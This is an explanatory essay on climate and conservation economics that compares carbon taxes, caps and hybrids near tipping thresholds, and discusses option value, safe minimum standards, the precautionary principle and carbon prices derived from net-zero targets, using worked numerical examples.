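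Estimates of ordinary climate damage may also be incomplete. Van Deelen (2026), in *With the ocean included, the social cost of carbon doubles*, reports on a new estimate that includes harm to the oceans. If that estimate is right, ocean harm adds more to the social cost of carbon than all eight tipping points do in Dietz and colleagues' main result.

### Using the range to set a tax

When Dietz and colleagues varied all their uncertain assumptions together, tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by 43 percent on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to 186 percent. With their starting price of 52 dollars, that interval gives a range of 52 to 149 dollars. This result supports a higher carbon price than one calculated without tipping points, but how much higher is very uncertain.

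The starting price is even less certain. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) adjusted published estimates to match experts' views on model structure and discounting, and obtained an average of 283 dollars with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 32 to 874 dollars. Adding a full charge for tipping points to the 283 dollars could count some of the risk twice, because the experts' views on model structure may already allow for it. Discounting future welfare by one more percentage point a year lowers the price by about 31 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to the main regression in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*. That is more than twice what Dietz and colleagues' eight tipping points add.

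Even a correctly calculated tax may leave a high chance of tipping. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the policy that would be best if there were no tipping point lets warming peak at 3.3°C, which would give a 73 percent chance of crossing their uncertain threshold. Raising the tax to account for the strongest feedback lowers the peak to 2.8°C and the chance to 58 percent. Cutting emissions further would cost more than the reduction in risk is worth in the model, so a government determined to avoid tipping would have to charge more than the model's best tax or limit emissions directly.

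## Tax or fixed limit when a threshold must not be crossed

A government that wants to keep emissions below a threshold can tax them heavily or cap them. If it knew what every cut would cost, it could reach the same level of emissions either way. But firms usually know more about these costs than the government does. A tax sets the price of emitting a tonne, but the government can't be sure how much firms will emit at that price. A cap limits the total but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain.

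### Weitzman's comparison

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which of these errors does less damage. In his model, the regulator has to choose a single tax rate or a single limit before learning the true costs, and then live with it for a while. The result is

Δ = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

- Δ is the advantage of the best tax over the best cap, in dollars. If it is negative, the cap is better.
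- σ² is the variance of marginal abatement cost, which is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate.
- c is the slope of marginal abatement cost, or how much more each further tonne costs to cut than the one before.
- b is the slope of marginal damage, or how much more harm each further tonne does than the one before.

A cap is therefore better when marginal damage is steeper than marginal abatement cost.

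Suppose the plant's marginal abatement cost is either 110 − e or 90 − e dollars per tonne, with equal probability, where e is its emissions in tonnes. The plant knows which, but the regulator doesn't. A cap of 60 tonnes costs the plant 1,250 dollars if its costs are high and 450 if they are low, an average of 850. Under a tax of 40 dollars per tonne, the plant emits 70 tonnes if its costs are high and 50 if they are low, and spends 800 dollars on abatement either way. Average abatement costs are 50 dollars lower under the tax because, compared with the cap, the plant cuts less when cutting is expensive and more when it is cheap.

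If every tonne does 40 dollars of damage, the variation in emissions under the tax doesn't change average damage, because emissions still average 60 tonnes. The tax is better by 50 dollars. Suppose instead that marginal damage is zero at 40 tonnes and rises by 2 dollars with each further tonne. Ten tonnes above the average add 500 dollars of damage, while ten below it prevent only 300. Average damage is therefore 500 dollars under the tax and 400 under the cap. After subtracting the tax's 50-dollar advantage from the first case, the cap is better by 50 dollars. The formula gives the same answers with c = 1, σ² = 100, and b = 0 in the first case and 2 in the second.

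Uncertainty about the damage does not appear in the formula because it affects both policies equally, unless costs and damages move together. If cutting emissions is most expensive in the years when pollution is most harmful, a tax lets the plant emit more in those years, which favours a cap.

A tax also performs badly when marginal abatement cost is nearly flat. If its slope c were 0.1 instead of 1, a ten-dollar error in the regulator's estimate would move emissions by 100 tonnes instead of ten. Weitzman thought taxes could go disastrously wrong in more situations than caps could. His example was an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government offered a price per flight, too few planes might come, so it would do better to order the number it needs.

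### A cliff at 60 tonnes

The formula treats marginal cost and marginal damage as straight lines near the best level of emissions, but marginal damage jumps at a threshold. Suppose that emissions of up to 60 tonnes from the plant are harmless, but anything more kills all the fish in the river, a loss of 10,000 dollars.

With a 40-dollar tax, the plant kills the fish half the time. The lowest tax that always prevents this is 50 dollars, which holds a high-cost plant at exactly 60 tonnes. But it also makes a low-cost plant cut to 40 tonnes, 20 tonnes further than necessary. Abatement costs 1,250 dollars on average under this tax and 850 dollars under a 60-tonne cap, which protects the fish equally well.

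The cap is 400 dollars better only if the extra cuts have no value. If each tonne also does 40 dollars of ordinary harm, for example to people's health, the tax and the cap do equally well, and the best policy in the table is to use both.

| Policy | Emissions if costs are high | Emissions if costs are low | Average abatement cost | Average total cost with ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $40 | 70 tonnes (fish die) | 50 tonnes | $800 | $8,200 |
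| Tax of $50 | 60 tonnes | 40 tonnes | $1,250 | $3,250 |
| Cap of 60 tonnes | 60 tonnes | 60 tonnes | $850 | $3,250 |
| Cap of 60 tonnes and tax of $40 | 60 tonnes | 50 tonnes | $1,025 | $3,225 |

The 50-dollar tax is safe only because the regulator knows the highest possible cost. If marginal abatement cost could turn out to be 130 − e, the plant would pay the tax and emit 80 tonnes. The cap would still keep emissions from crossing the threshold, though abatement would cost 2,450 dollars.

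A tax is less risky when many plants have unrelated costs. Suppose 100 such plants share a river that dies if their total emissions pass 6,000 tonnes. If their costs rise and fall together, the tax still has to be 50 dollars. If each plant's costs are independent, the errors largely cancel out, and a tax of 43 dollars leaves only about a one-in-1,000 chance of passing 6,000 tonnes. Weitzman similarly found that independent costs favour a tax, but he compared the tax with a separate quota for each plant. In this example, a tradable cap of 6,000 tonnes would do better than either. It would cost about 800 dollars per plant, compared with 925 under the tax, and would keep total emissions within the limit as long as the plants complied.

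### A tax schedule that includes the cliff

Weitzman admitted that there is no good theoretical reason to consider only a single price or a single quantity, and said he chose them because they are simple and familiar. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that caps outperform taxes in his analysis only because of this restriction. If the tax schedule follows the whole damage curve, a single firm will choose the best level of emissions whatever its costs are. The regulator also needs less information, because it has to estimate only the damage, while the best flat tax or cap also depends on the range of possible abatement costs.

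In the cliff example with ordinary harm, the schedule would charge 40 dollars a tonne plus 10,000 dollars if emissions pass 60 tonnes. The plant would emit 60 tonnes if its costs were high and 50 if they were low, the same as under the combined cap and tax.

The schedule and the cap lead to different outcomes when abatement is extremely expensive. If marginal abatement cost were 300 − e, staying at 60 tonnes would cost society 31,200 dollars, including ordinary harm, while letting the plant emit 260 tonnes and kill the fish would cost 21,200. The plant would cross the threshold under the schedule but not under the cap, and crossing is the better outcome if the fish are really worth 10,000 dollars.

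An irreversible overshoot does not by itself rule out a tax schedule, provided that the charge includes the whole permanent loss. But that loss is hard to estimate, and the charge is hard to collect. If no finite charge is high enough, the schedule becomes a cap, which Kaplow and Shavell describe as a tax of zero up to the limit and an infinite tax above it. A judgment-proof plant may also ignore a charge that it could never pay. Fines for breaking a cap have the same weakness, so a regulator that can't risk an overshoot has to be able to stop the plant before it reaches 60 tonnes.

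Kaplow and Shavell also propose a flat tax that the regulator revises as it learns about costs. Irreversible harm is a problem for this approach, because a regulator who starts with a 40-dollar tax has a 50 percent chance of learning that the plant's costs are high only after the fish have died.

Starting with a 50-dollar tax is safer. If the plant emits 40 tonnes, the regulator can infer that its costs are low and reduce the tax to 30 dollars, raising emissions to 60. When emissions below the threshold are harmless, this costs an average of 400 dollars more than the cap in the first year and nothing extra after that. But a high-cost plant that anticipates the tax cut could emit only 40 tonnes in the first year, at an extra cost of 200 dollars, to make its costs look low. It would then save 1,400 dollars the next year by emitting 80 tonnes under the lower tax, and the fish would die. Kaplow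 and Shavell acknowledge that firms will behave strategically. This is a much more serious problem when the regulator can't correct a mistake.

With several plants, the harm from one plant's next tonne depends on what the others emit. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to predict the resulting tax rate after a few periods, but bad predictions may destroy a river before then. A separate schedule for each plant avoids this problem, but Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, find that a rising price raises total abatement costs because firms end up with different marginal costs. In the example, a high-cost plant at 60 tonnes pays 50 dollars to cut its last tonne and a low-cost plant at 50 tonnes pays 40. Letting the first emit one tonne more and the second one tonne less would save about 10 dollars, but separate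 schedules don't allow this.

Kaplow and Shavell's best answer for this case is a set of tradable permits with different fees for use. Suppose two plants share a river whose fish die if total discharge exceeds 120 tonnes. The fee would be 40 dollars for each of the first 120 permits and the full value of the fish for the next one. This is a tax schedule in theory, but in practice it is very close to a tradable cap with a minimum price.

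### Price floors and price ceilings

Marc Roberts and Michael Spence proposed a hybrid of this kind in 1976. The government issues a fixed number of tradable permits. It pays firms a set amount for each permit they don't use, which puts a floor under the permit price. Firms that emit more than their permits allow pay a set penalty per extra tonne. This puts a ceiling on the permit price, because no firm will pay more for a permit than the penalty for not having one.

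The hybrid works well when damage rises gradually. In the earlier case, where marginal damage rises by 2 dollars with each tonne above 40, suppose the plant has 60 permits, with a price floor of about 33 dollars and a ceiling of about 47. If its costs are high, it emits about 63 tonnes and pays the penalty on three of them. If they are low, it emits about 57 tonnes and returns three permits. The combined cost of abatement and damage averages 1,233 dollars, the lowest possible figure, compared with 1,250 under the cap and 1,300 under the 40-dollar tax.

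When emissions must stay below a threshold, a price floor is still useful because it can only reduce emissions further, as the 40-dollar tax does when combined with the cap. A price ceiling is dangerous because it lets firms exceed the cap, and it takes effect only when permits become expensive, which is when firms most want to do so. With a ceiling of 45 dollars, a high-cost plant would pay the penalty rather than make the last few cuts, so it would emit 65 tonnes and kill the fish.

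A ceiling of 50 dollars or more never takes effect in this example, so it does no harm but gives no protection against high costs. A government that wants to soften price rises can instead hold back some of the 60 permits and sell them when the price is high. This keeps the limit in force but doesn't lower the cost of staying at 60 tonnes.

### How steep climate damage would have to be

The river example favours a cap partly because the regulator controls what kills the fish, whereas a government that caps carbon dioxide does not directly control the temperature. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested how much this matters by comparing taxes and tradable caps in a version of DICE under more than a thousand combinations of uncertain conditions.

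In his model, damage depends on warming divided by 3°C, raised to a power. The usual power is 2. With higher powers, damage stays small up to 3°C and then rises very steeply.

| Power | Output lost at 3°C | Output lost at 6°C | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% | 4.9% | Tax, by $118 billion |
| 6 | 1.3% | 45% | About equal |
| 12 | 1.3% | 98% | Cap, by more than $600 billion |

Caps therefore do better than taxes only if 6°C of warming would destroy about half of the world's output or more, and 3°C would do little harm. Even then, the best cap is at most 10 percent better than the best tax. At a power of 12, each policy is worth more than 34 trillion dollars because it prevents a catastrophe, so they differ by less than 2 percent. With gradual damage, by contrast, the best tax is worth 138 billion dollars and the best cap 20 billion.

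The cap's advantage is also small because nobody knows exactly how much carbon dioxide will stay in the air or how much warming it will cause. A cap therefore has to be strict enough for the worst case, so it usually cuts emissions more than necessary, as a high tax does. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies would weaken the case for caps further. Pizer shows that if the threshold's location has a standard deviation of 3°C, the expected damage curve becomes about as smooth as the usual one. He left this uncertainty out of his main simulations, and the omission favours caps.

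The model also favours taxes by assuming a finite number of possible conditions, which guarantees that some tax is high enough to prevent catastrophe. That might not be true in reality. The percentages also make the choice between a tax and a limit look less important than it is. At a power of 12, the wrong policy costs about five times as many dollars as it does when damage is gradual. But Pizer is right that making the policy strict enough matters more than choosing between the two. At that power, the best tax rises from about 10 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2010 to more than 136 dollars in 2060. With gradual damage, it rises only from about 2 dollars to 8.

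In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer (1998) give a more general reason to tax carbon dioxide. The damage comes from the stock in the atmosphere, which in their data is 34 times a year's emissions. If a tax lets emissions rise 10 percent above the target for a year, the stock grows by only an extra 0.3 percent, so the damage from the next tonne hardly changes.

Newell and Pizer adapt Weitzman's formula by multiplying b, the slope of marginal damage, to account for the years each tonne stays in the air. With their figures for discounting, decay and growth, the multiplier is about 25. Even then, a cap would do as well as a tax over one year only if marginal damage were 7,300 times as steep as they estimate, and over 40 years only if it were 360 times as steep. Damage that steep would also justify eliminating carbon dioxide emissions almost at once. They therefore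 consider it inconsistent to choose a cap but make only small cuts, as in the Kyoto Protocol.

This argument is weaker if errors in the cost estimate last. Newell and Pizer assume that a cost shock fades by a fifth each year. If the shock is permanent, emissions under a tax miss the target in the same direction every year, and the effect on the stock builds up. A lasting fall in the cost of clean technology also lowers future emissions, which reduces the damage from a tonne emitted today. Costs and damages then move together, which favours a cap. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, find that such persistent shocks matter as much to the choice as the slopes.

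The case for a tax is also weaker near a threshold. Suppose the river dies once total discharges over time pass 10,000 tonnes. At 5,000 tonnes, an extra ten tonnes in one year do little harm, because the regulator can raise the tax the next year. At 9,940 tonnes, the plant can safely emit only 60 more, and the problem is the same as in the cliff example. Newell and Pizer therefore suggest that a distant threshold may call for a tax now and a cap later, while an imminent one favours an immediate cap.

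### Getting countries to agree on a limit

A government can impose a cap on its own plants, but countries that share a threshold have to agree on a cap. They can agree much more easily if they know where the threshold is.

Suppose each of ten countries would lose 30 dollars in a catastrophe, and cutting a tonne costs one dollar. If they know that 100 tonnes of cuts will prevent the catastrophe, and nine countries have cut ten tonnes each, the tenth can avoid the 30-dollar loss by spending ten dollars. Every country then has a reason to do its share if it expects the others to do theirs.

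Now suppose the cuts needed could be anywhere from 50 to 150 tonnes, with every amount equally likely. The countries would still be better off if each cut 15 tonnes, because each would spend 15 dollars to avoid losing 30. But if nine of them do this, the tenth can reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to zero. That is worth 4.50 dollars to it and costs 15, so it will prefer to do nothing. The other countries have the same incentive, so the agreement fails.

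Scott Barrett, Astrid Dannenberg and others have tested this idea in laboratory games. Each player in a group decides how much of their own money to spend on preventing a catastrophe that would cost all of them. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, groups that know the threshold can usually coordinate to avoid crossing it. When the threshold is uncertain, cooperation collapses and catastrophe is almost certain. Players still contribute more than they do when there is no threshold, so warning of one seems to help even when nobody knows where it is.

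Governments negotiate for years and can punish each other in ways that players in a short game can't, so the collapse may be less complete outside the laboratory. But an international tax would not avoid the problem. In the ten-country example with an uncertain threshold, cutting a tonne is worth three dollars to the group but only 30 cents to the country that cuts it, so a country acting alone would set its tax at a tenth of the right level.

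## Irreversible loss, option value and safe minimum standards

A loss is irreversible if nobody can undo it, as when a species dies out. Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, distinguish this biological irreversibility from economic irreversibility, which sets in earlier, when recovery is still possible but would cost too much. Both kinds make it more valuable to wait for information before deciding, because people who later learn that an irreversible decision was a mistake have to live with it.

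### The value of deciding later

Suppose a company wants to mine a valley that contains the only population of a wild plant. The mine would earn 50 million dollars in each of two periods but would wipe out the plant, which yields a drug worth 40 million in the first period. In the second period the drug will be worth 80 million if doctors find a new use for it, or nothing if chemists find a cheap substitute. The two outcomes are equally likely, and nobody will know which one will occur until the first period ends.

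| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine now | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Never mine | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Mine in the second period whatever happens | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Wait, then decide | 40 | 65 | 105 |

The best plan is to wait, then keep the plant if it turns out to be worth 80 million dollars and mine if it turns out to be worth nothing. A one-off comparison of mining now with never mining leaves out the option to wait, and favours the mine by 20 million dollars. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, pointed out this omission in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

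The information is worth 15 million dollars, the difference between the value of waiting to decide (105 million) and the value of the best plan that spares the valley at first but doesn't use the information (90 million). Economists call this the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The option value used in finance is only 5 million, because it also subtracts the 10 million that society gives up by waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) sets out the exact relation between the two.

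A regulator can add quasi-option value to a price, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify a ban. Suppose the company must mine now or hand the site back to the government, which can license a mine later. If the government charged 90 million dollars, the company would mine and keep 10 million. Adding the quasi-option value raises the charge to 105 million, and the company would hand the site back. But if the mine could earn 60 million in the first period instead of 50, the company would pay the charge and mine, and society would be 5 million better off than if it had waited.

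The extra charge is unnecessary if the company keeps the right to mine later and expects to pay for whatever harm is known by then. Mining now would earn it 20 million after it paid 80 million for the expected harm, while waiting and mining only if the plant proved worthless would earn it 25 million on average.

### Abatement can be irreversible too

Money spent on cutting pollution may also be impossible to recover. Suppose a filter costs 1,000 dollars and has no other use. A pollutant is equally likely to do 2,400 dollars of harm over the years or none, and scientists will know which in a year. Installing the filter now gains 200 dollars on average.

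If only 240 dollars of the harm would occur in the first year, waiting gains 580 dollars on average, because half the time the plant never has to buy the filter. If the first year's pollution could do more than 1,000 dollars of harm, the plant should install the filter now. Option value can therefore raise or lower the best price on pollution, depending on which commitment would cause the larger loss if it proved to be a mistake.

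The "irreversibility effect" is the finding that the prospect of learning makes it best to commit less now. It is easiest to prove for all-or-nothing choices like the mine. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

### From Ciriacy-Wantrup to Bishop

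Calculating an option value requires a probability and a value for each outcome, and nobody can estimate either for most endangered species. In *Resource Conservation* (1952), the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard, a rule to keep a resource above the level at which its loss becomes irreversible. The standard was meant to keep the resource out of the range just above that level, which he called the critical zone. He had in mind animal and plant species, scenic land and the storage capacity of groundwater basins.

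He preferred to define the standard by conservation practices, because the edge of the critical zone is usually too uncertain to express as a number. According to Seidl and Tisdell, his original rule had no exception for cost. He wrote that the standard "should actually be realized under all conditions", and economists were to find the cheapest way of meeting it. He expected the cost to be small if people acted before the situation became desperate.

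The exception became widely known through *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop 1978), which called for avoiding extinction unless the social costs are unacceptably large. *The Economics of Endangered Species* (Bishop 1977) had already worked out the idea, using the California condor as its main case. About 50 of the birds were left, and their last major nesting area was thought to contain oil and gas. Bishop estimated that protecting them would cost about 3 million dollars a year, mostly in oil left in the ground, and compared this with about 1 percent of what Americans spent on chewing gum.

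### A game against nature

Bishop based the standard on game theory. Society chooses whether to save a species, and an imaginary opponent, nature, chooses whether the species turns out to matter. If nobody knows the probabilities, society can use the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is called minimax when it is applied to losses.

Suppose a species holds the only cure for a disease that may appear. Without the cure, the disease would cost 300 million dollars. Saving the species costs 60 million, roughly the present value of 3 million dollars a year at a discount rate of 5 percent.

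| Losses in millions of dollars | Disease never appears | Disease appears | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the species | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Let it die out | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The minimax rule is to save the species. But Bishop recognized that it would also require paying $299,999,999 to avoid a possible $300 million loss, however unlikely, and he called the rule ultra-conservative. He also doubted that anyone could fill in such a table for a real species.

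Bishop later gave up this justification because of a further problem. Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, found that two equally plausible games give opposite recommendations. In one, the disease already exists, but nobody knows whether the species holds a cure.

| Losses in millions of dollars | Species holds the cure | No cure | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
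| Save the species | 60 | 360 | 360 |
| Let it die out | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The worst case is now paying to save the species and suffering the disease anyway, so the minimax choice is to let the species go extinct, even though the cost of saving it and the value of the cure have not changed.

Another rule, minimax regret, gives the same answer in both games. Regret is the difference between the loss people suffer and the smallest loss they could have suffered had they known what nature would do. In both tables the largest regret is 60 million dollars for saving the species and 240 million for letting it die out. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum, which is saving the species.

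This removes the reversal, but minimax regret still takes no account of probabilities. Under that rule, the species should be saved at any cost below 150 million dollars, even if the chance of needing or finding a cure is one in a million. Comparing average losses also gives the same answer in both games, which is to pay the 60 million only if that chance is above 20 percent.

Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, defend caution when probabilities are missing. They describe a dam that may cool a river enough to wipe out a fish species. Someone with no further information might give extinction and survival a probability of one half each. But the fish could survive either because the water stays warm enough or because it finds new habitat. Counting these as separate outcomes lowers the probability of extinction to one third, though nobody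 has learned anything. This is a fair objection to inventing equal probabilities, but a less convincing reason to ignore rough evidence when biologists have some.

### Who decides what is unacceptably large?

Bishop left it to society to set the limit on costs. He argued that economists can estimate the cost of saving a species, but that how much the present generation should give up for later ones is a question of fairness. Bishop and Scott compare the present generation to a trustee. American law expects trustees to take fewer risks with other people's property than they might with their own, and to put preserving it ahead of making it grow. The comparison supports a high limit but doesn't provide a figure.

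The safe minimum standard may become no different from cost-benefit analysis once someone chooses the cost that counts as unacceptable. Bishop's own comparison of the two approaches partly supports this concern. John Krutilla and Anthony Fisher, who favoured a modified cost-benefit analysis, wanted to give preservation the benefit of the doubt because analysts could not measure option value and several other benefits. Bishop concluded that, in practice, both approaches would allow development only if the measurable cost of avoiding extinction was unacceptably large.

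Cost-benefit analysis and a safe minimum standard can still disagree when the measured benefits are small. Bishop and Scott discuss David Simpson and Amy Craft's estimate that losing a quarter of the world's species would cost 111 billion dollars in lost medicines, about 0.01 percent of gross world product. In one scenario, one additional species was worth about 33,000 dollars to drug research. On that figure alone, no cost-benefit test would support spending 3 million dollars a year on the condor. A safe minimum standard could, because it puts the burden of proof on those who would let the bird die out. Bishop and Scott note that the estimate covers only medicines and depends on how easily one drug can replace another.

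Any limit on cost still implies a value. A legislature that would pay 60 million dollars to save the condor but not 600 million has in effect valued it between the two. This prices the species as a whole without pricing each bird or acre. The legislature also has to consider what other species need. When Bishop wrote, the federal government listed 188 kinds of mammals, birds and reptiles as threatened, and protecting them at 3 million dollars each would have cost 564 million a year. Bishop thought most would cost far less, because few of them lived on land with oil beneath it.

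Seidl and Tisdell object that cost-benefit analysis can't determine when a cost is "unacceptably large", because the answer depends on institutions and values. They suggest settling it through public discussion. This would decide who sets the limit, but the participants would still have to weigh the cost against something.

Bishop and Scott stress that a safe minimum standard is a target, and they leave open how a government should reach it. They say that direct controls such as bans may turn out to be the cheapest way to save species, but that there is room to explore incentives such as taxes.

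### When stopping at the edge is the best policy

Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, show that a safe minimum standard can sometimes pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. In their model there is no risk of catastrophe as long as pollution stays at or below a known level. Above it, the yearly hazard rises gradually from zero. Stopping at the edge is best if

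h′ × (A − C) / (r × (r + k)) ≥ m

Here h′ is the increase in the hazard from the first unit of pollution past the edge, and A is the yearly loss after a catastrophe. C is the yearly cost of staying at the edge, which people stop paying once the catastrophe happens. The discount rate is r, k is the share of pollution that decays each year, and m is the marginal abatement cost at the edge. The left side is the expected cost of the first risky unit, which equals the risk-averting part of a Pigouvian price on it.

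In the river example, suppose pollution builds up, 10 percent of it decays each year, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The fish are safe while the stock of pollution is at most 600 tonnes. The plant can hold the stock at that level by emitting 60 tonnes a year. Its marginal abatement cost is then 40 dollars a tonne, and its total abatement cost is 800 dollars a year.

| Extra yearly hazard from the first tonne past the edge | Stopping at 600 tonnes is best if the yearly loss is at least |
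|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | $3,800 |
| 0.001 percentage points | $30,800 |
| Zero | No loss is large enough |

Lower bounds on the hazard and the loss can be enough to justify the standard. If biologists are sure that the first tonne adds at least 0.01 percentage points to the hazard, and the fishery is worth at least 3,800 dollars a year, the standard is best. But if the hazard's slope is zero at the edge, accepting some risk is best, however steeply the hazard rises further on.

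This last result weakens the standard when the edge is uncertain. Margolis and Nævdal suggest applying their condition at the lowest level where the edge might be. But if the edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 700 tonnes, the first tonne past 500 adds almost no expected hazard, because the edge is probably higher. Their condition then favours going a little past 500 tonnes. Diekert notes that some other studies of unknown thresholds support a safe minimum standard, while others support less precaution.

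### Gardiner's conditions and Sunstein's objection

Nævdal's short encyclopedia entry, *Safe Minimum Standard (SMS)* (2013), extends the rule to any decision that could lead to catastrophe. The decision-maker sorts the possible actions into risky and non-risky ones and chooses a non-risky one. This resembles the precautionary principle. According to Carter and Peterson's *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, the core idea of that principle is that it is sometimes right to take preventive action instead of waiting for more information.

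The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when that is right in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Adapting conditions from John Rawls, he argued that people should follow the maximin rule when

- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about gains beyond what the most cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept;
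- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The second condition has much the same effect as Bishop's exception for cost, because people who care little about the gains they give up will see little cost in precaution. The third condition rules out many ordinary cases. For example, a loss of 300 million dollars would not ruin a large country, so maximin would not apply to the disease example under Gardiner's principle.

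The fourth condition answers an objection from another philosopher, Neil Manson, that any precaution could itself lead to some imaginable disaster. It does not address the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution often carries realistic risks of its own. Sunstein said the precautionary principle, taken strictly, forbids both regulation and inaction, since either may do serious harm.

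In a working paper, for example, Bishop praises Allen Kneese's 1973 argument that the extra cost of generating electricity from coal was too small to justify the risks of nuclear power. Kneese treated coal as the cautious choice, but burning coal kills people through air pollution and warms the planet by releasing carbon dioxide. When neither option is safe, a regulator has to compare how likely and how severe each harm is.

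*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a milder rule that gives extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring the rest. In the first disease game, a regulator who treated the disease as twice as likely as it was would save the species once its actual chance passed 10 percent, instead of 20 percent.

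## Carbon prices derived from a target instead of from damages

A legislature deciding how much warming to accept often has no reliable estimate of the damage, but it can still use a tax to carry out its decision cheaply. A target-consistent price is the carbon price that should bring emissions to a chosen target. Economists derive it from abatement costs instead of damages.

### Choosing the standard first

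Baumol and Oates proposed this method in 1971 for ordinary air and water pollution. It has four steps:

1. The government chooses a standard, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide in a city's air. It uses evidence about health or fish, and accepts that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.
2. It charges every polluter the same tax per unit of pollution.
3. If pollution stays above the standard, it raises the tax.
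4. If the standard proves cheap to meet, it can tighten it.

The two plants in the earlier example each emit 100 tonnes and have marginal abatement costs of 100 − e and 200 − 2e dollars. The government decides to limit their total emissions into the river to 110 tonnes. It tries a tax of 40 dollars, and emissions fall only to 140 tonnes. It then raises the tax to 60 dollars, and the plants emit 40 and 70 tonnes, which meets the limit at a total abatement cost of 2,700 dollars. The government can find this tax without knowing how much damage a tonne does to the river.

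As with a Pigouvian tax, the plants end up with equal marginal abatement costs, so they meet the standard at the lowest total cost. Baumol and Oates prove that this holds for any firm that minimizes the cost of what it produces and can't influence the prices of its inputs, even if it pursues growth or sales instead of profit. They cite a case in which uniform charges would have met a water standard at about half the cost of direct controls.

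Unlike a Pigouvian tax, the price doesn't imply that 110 tonnes is the right amount. The best total is 140 tonnes if each tonne does 40 dollars of harm, and 80 tonnes if each does 80 dollars. The 110-tonne standard is too strict in the first case and too loose in the second, and in both it leaves society 300 dollars worse off than the best total would. The tax is 60 dollars either way, because it depends only on the cost of tightening the standard by one more tonne.

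Baumol and Oates therefore wanted governments to use standards sparingly. They thought a standard was justified when pollution was clearly doing great harm and large cuts were affordable, so that almost any substantial reduction would be an improvement. A river that is already dead can fail to meet these conditions, since a standard of 50 tonnes may cost a lot and save no fish. Where the conditions are met, they called it "perverse perfectionism" to reject a standard because it might not be optimal.

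Tradable permits, like taxes, can put a price on a standard. *Efficiency without Optimality* credits John Dales with proposing them in 1968. The same year, Allen Kneese and Blair Bower suggested the uniform charges that Baumol and Oates later analysed.

### From a net-zero date to a price

For carbon dioxide, the usual standard is a date for reaching net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit. Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon*, describe how to get from that date to a price:

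1. Choose the year of net zero. Temperatures roughly stabilize once the whole world gets there, so the choice of year is largely a choice about how much warming to accept.
2. Choose a path of emissions to that year. The simplest is a straight line, but policymakers can cut faster or slower at first if they think the trade-off worthwhile.
3. Use a model of the energy system to estimate the price that would keep emissions on the path for about the next ten years, given the other climate policies in force.
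4. Repeat the exercise every few years with new information.

The third step stops after about ten years because nobody knows what clean technology will cost in 2045. Models can more reliably estimate how many coal plants would close in the next few years at a carbon price of 50 dollars a tonne.

Kaufman and colleagues applied the method to the United States with the GCAM-USA model, using straight-line paths. The table shows their benchmark prices in 2018 dollars, from the team's summary, *Net Zero Carbon Prices*. It also shows the cuts each path requires by 2030, from Hultman and Krawczyk's *Connecting a near-term carbon price to a long-term net-zero emissions target*.

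| Year of net zero | Emissions in 2030, compared with 2005 | Price per tonne in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 35% lower | $32 |
| 2050 | 42% lower | $52 |
| 2040 | 57% lower | $93 |

Varying the assumptions for the 2050 target produced prices of 34 to 64 dollars in 2025 and 77 to 124 dollars in 2030. Assumptions about other policies and the price of oil mattered most.

These prices are low for such a large change in the economy. *Net zero-consistent carbon pricing* explains that its scenarios combine the price with energy efficiency policies, air pollution rules and early support for technologies such as electric cars, and that innovation may make later cuts cheaper. The United States also had many coal plants that it could replace at relatively low cost.

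The estimates rest on information from 2019, before the pandemic, and are now out of date. Inflation alone would raise the 2025 range to roughly 44 to 82 dollars in 2025 money. The United States reached 2025 without a federal carbon price. Congress subsidized clean technology heavily through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, then cut back many of the subsidies in July 2025. Delay also raises the carbon price needed, because emissions must fall faster. A country that has 23 years left to reach zero instead of 30, and starts from the same emissions, must cut about 30 percent more each year. Cheaper batteries and solar panels lower the price needed. The fourth step, updating the estimates, exists to account for such changes, and without it 77 to 124 dollars should not serve as a current estimate for 2030.

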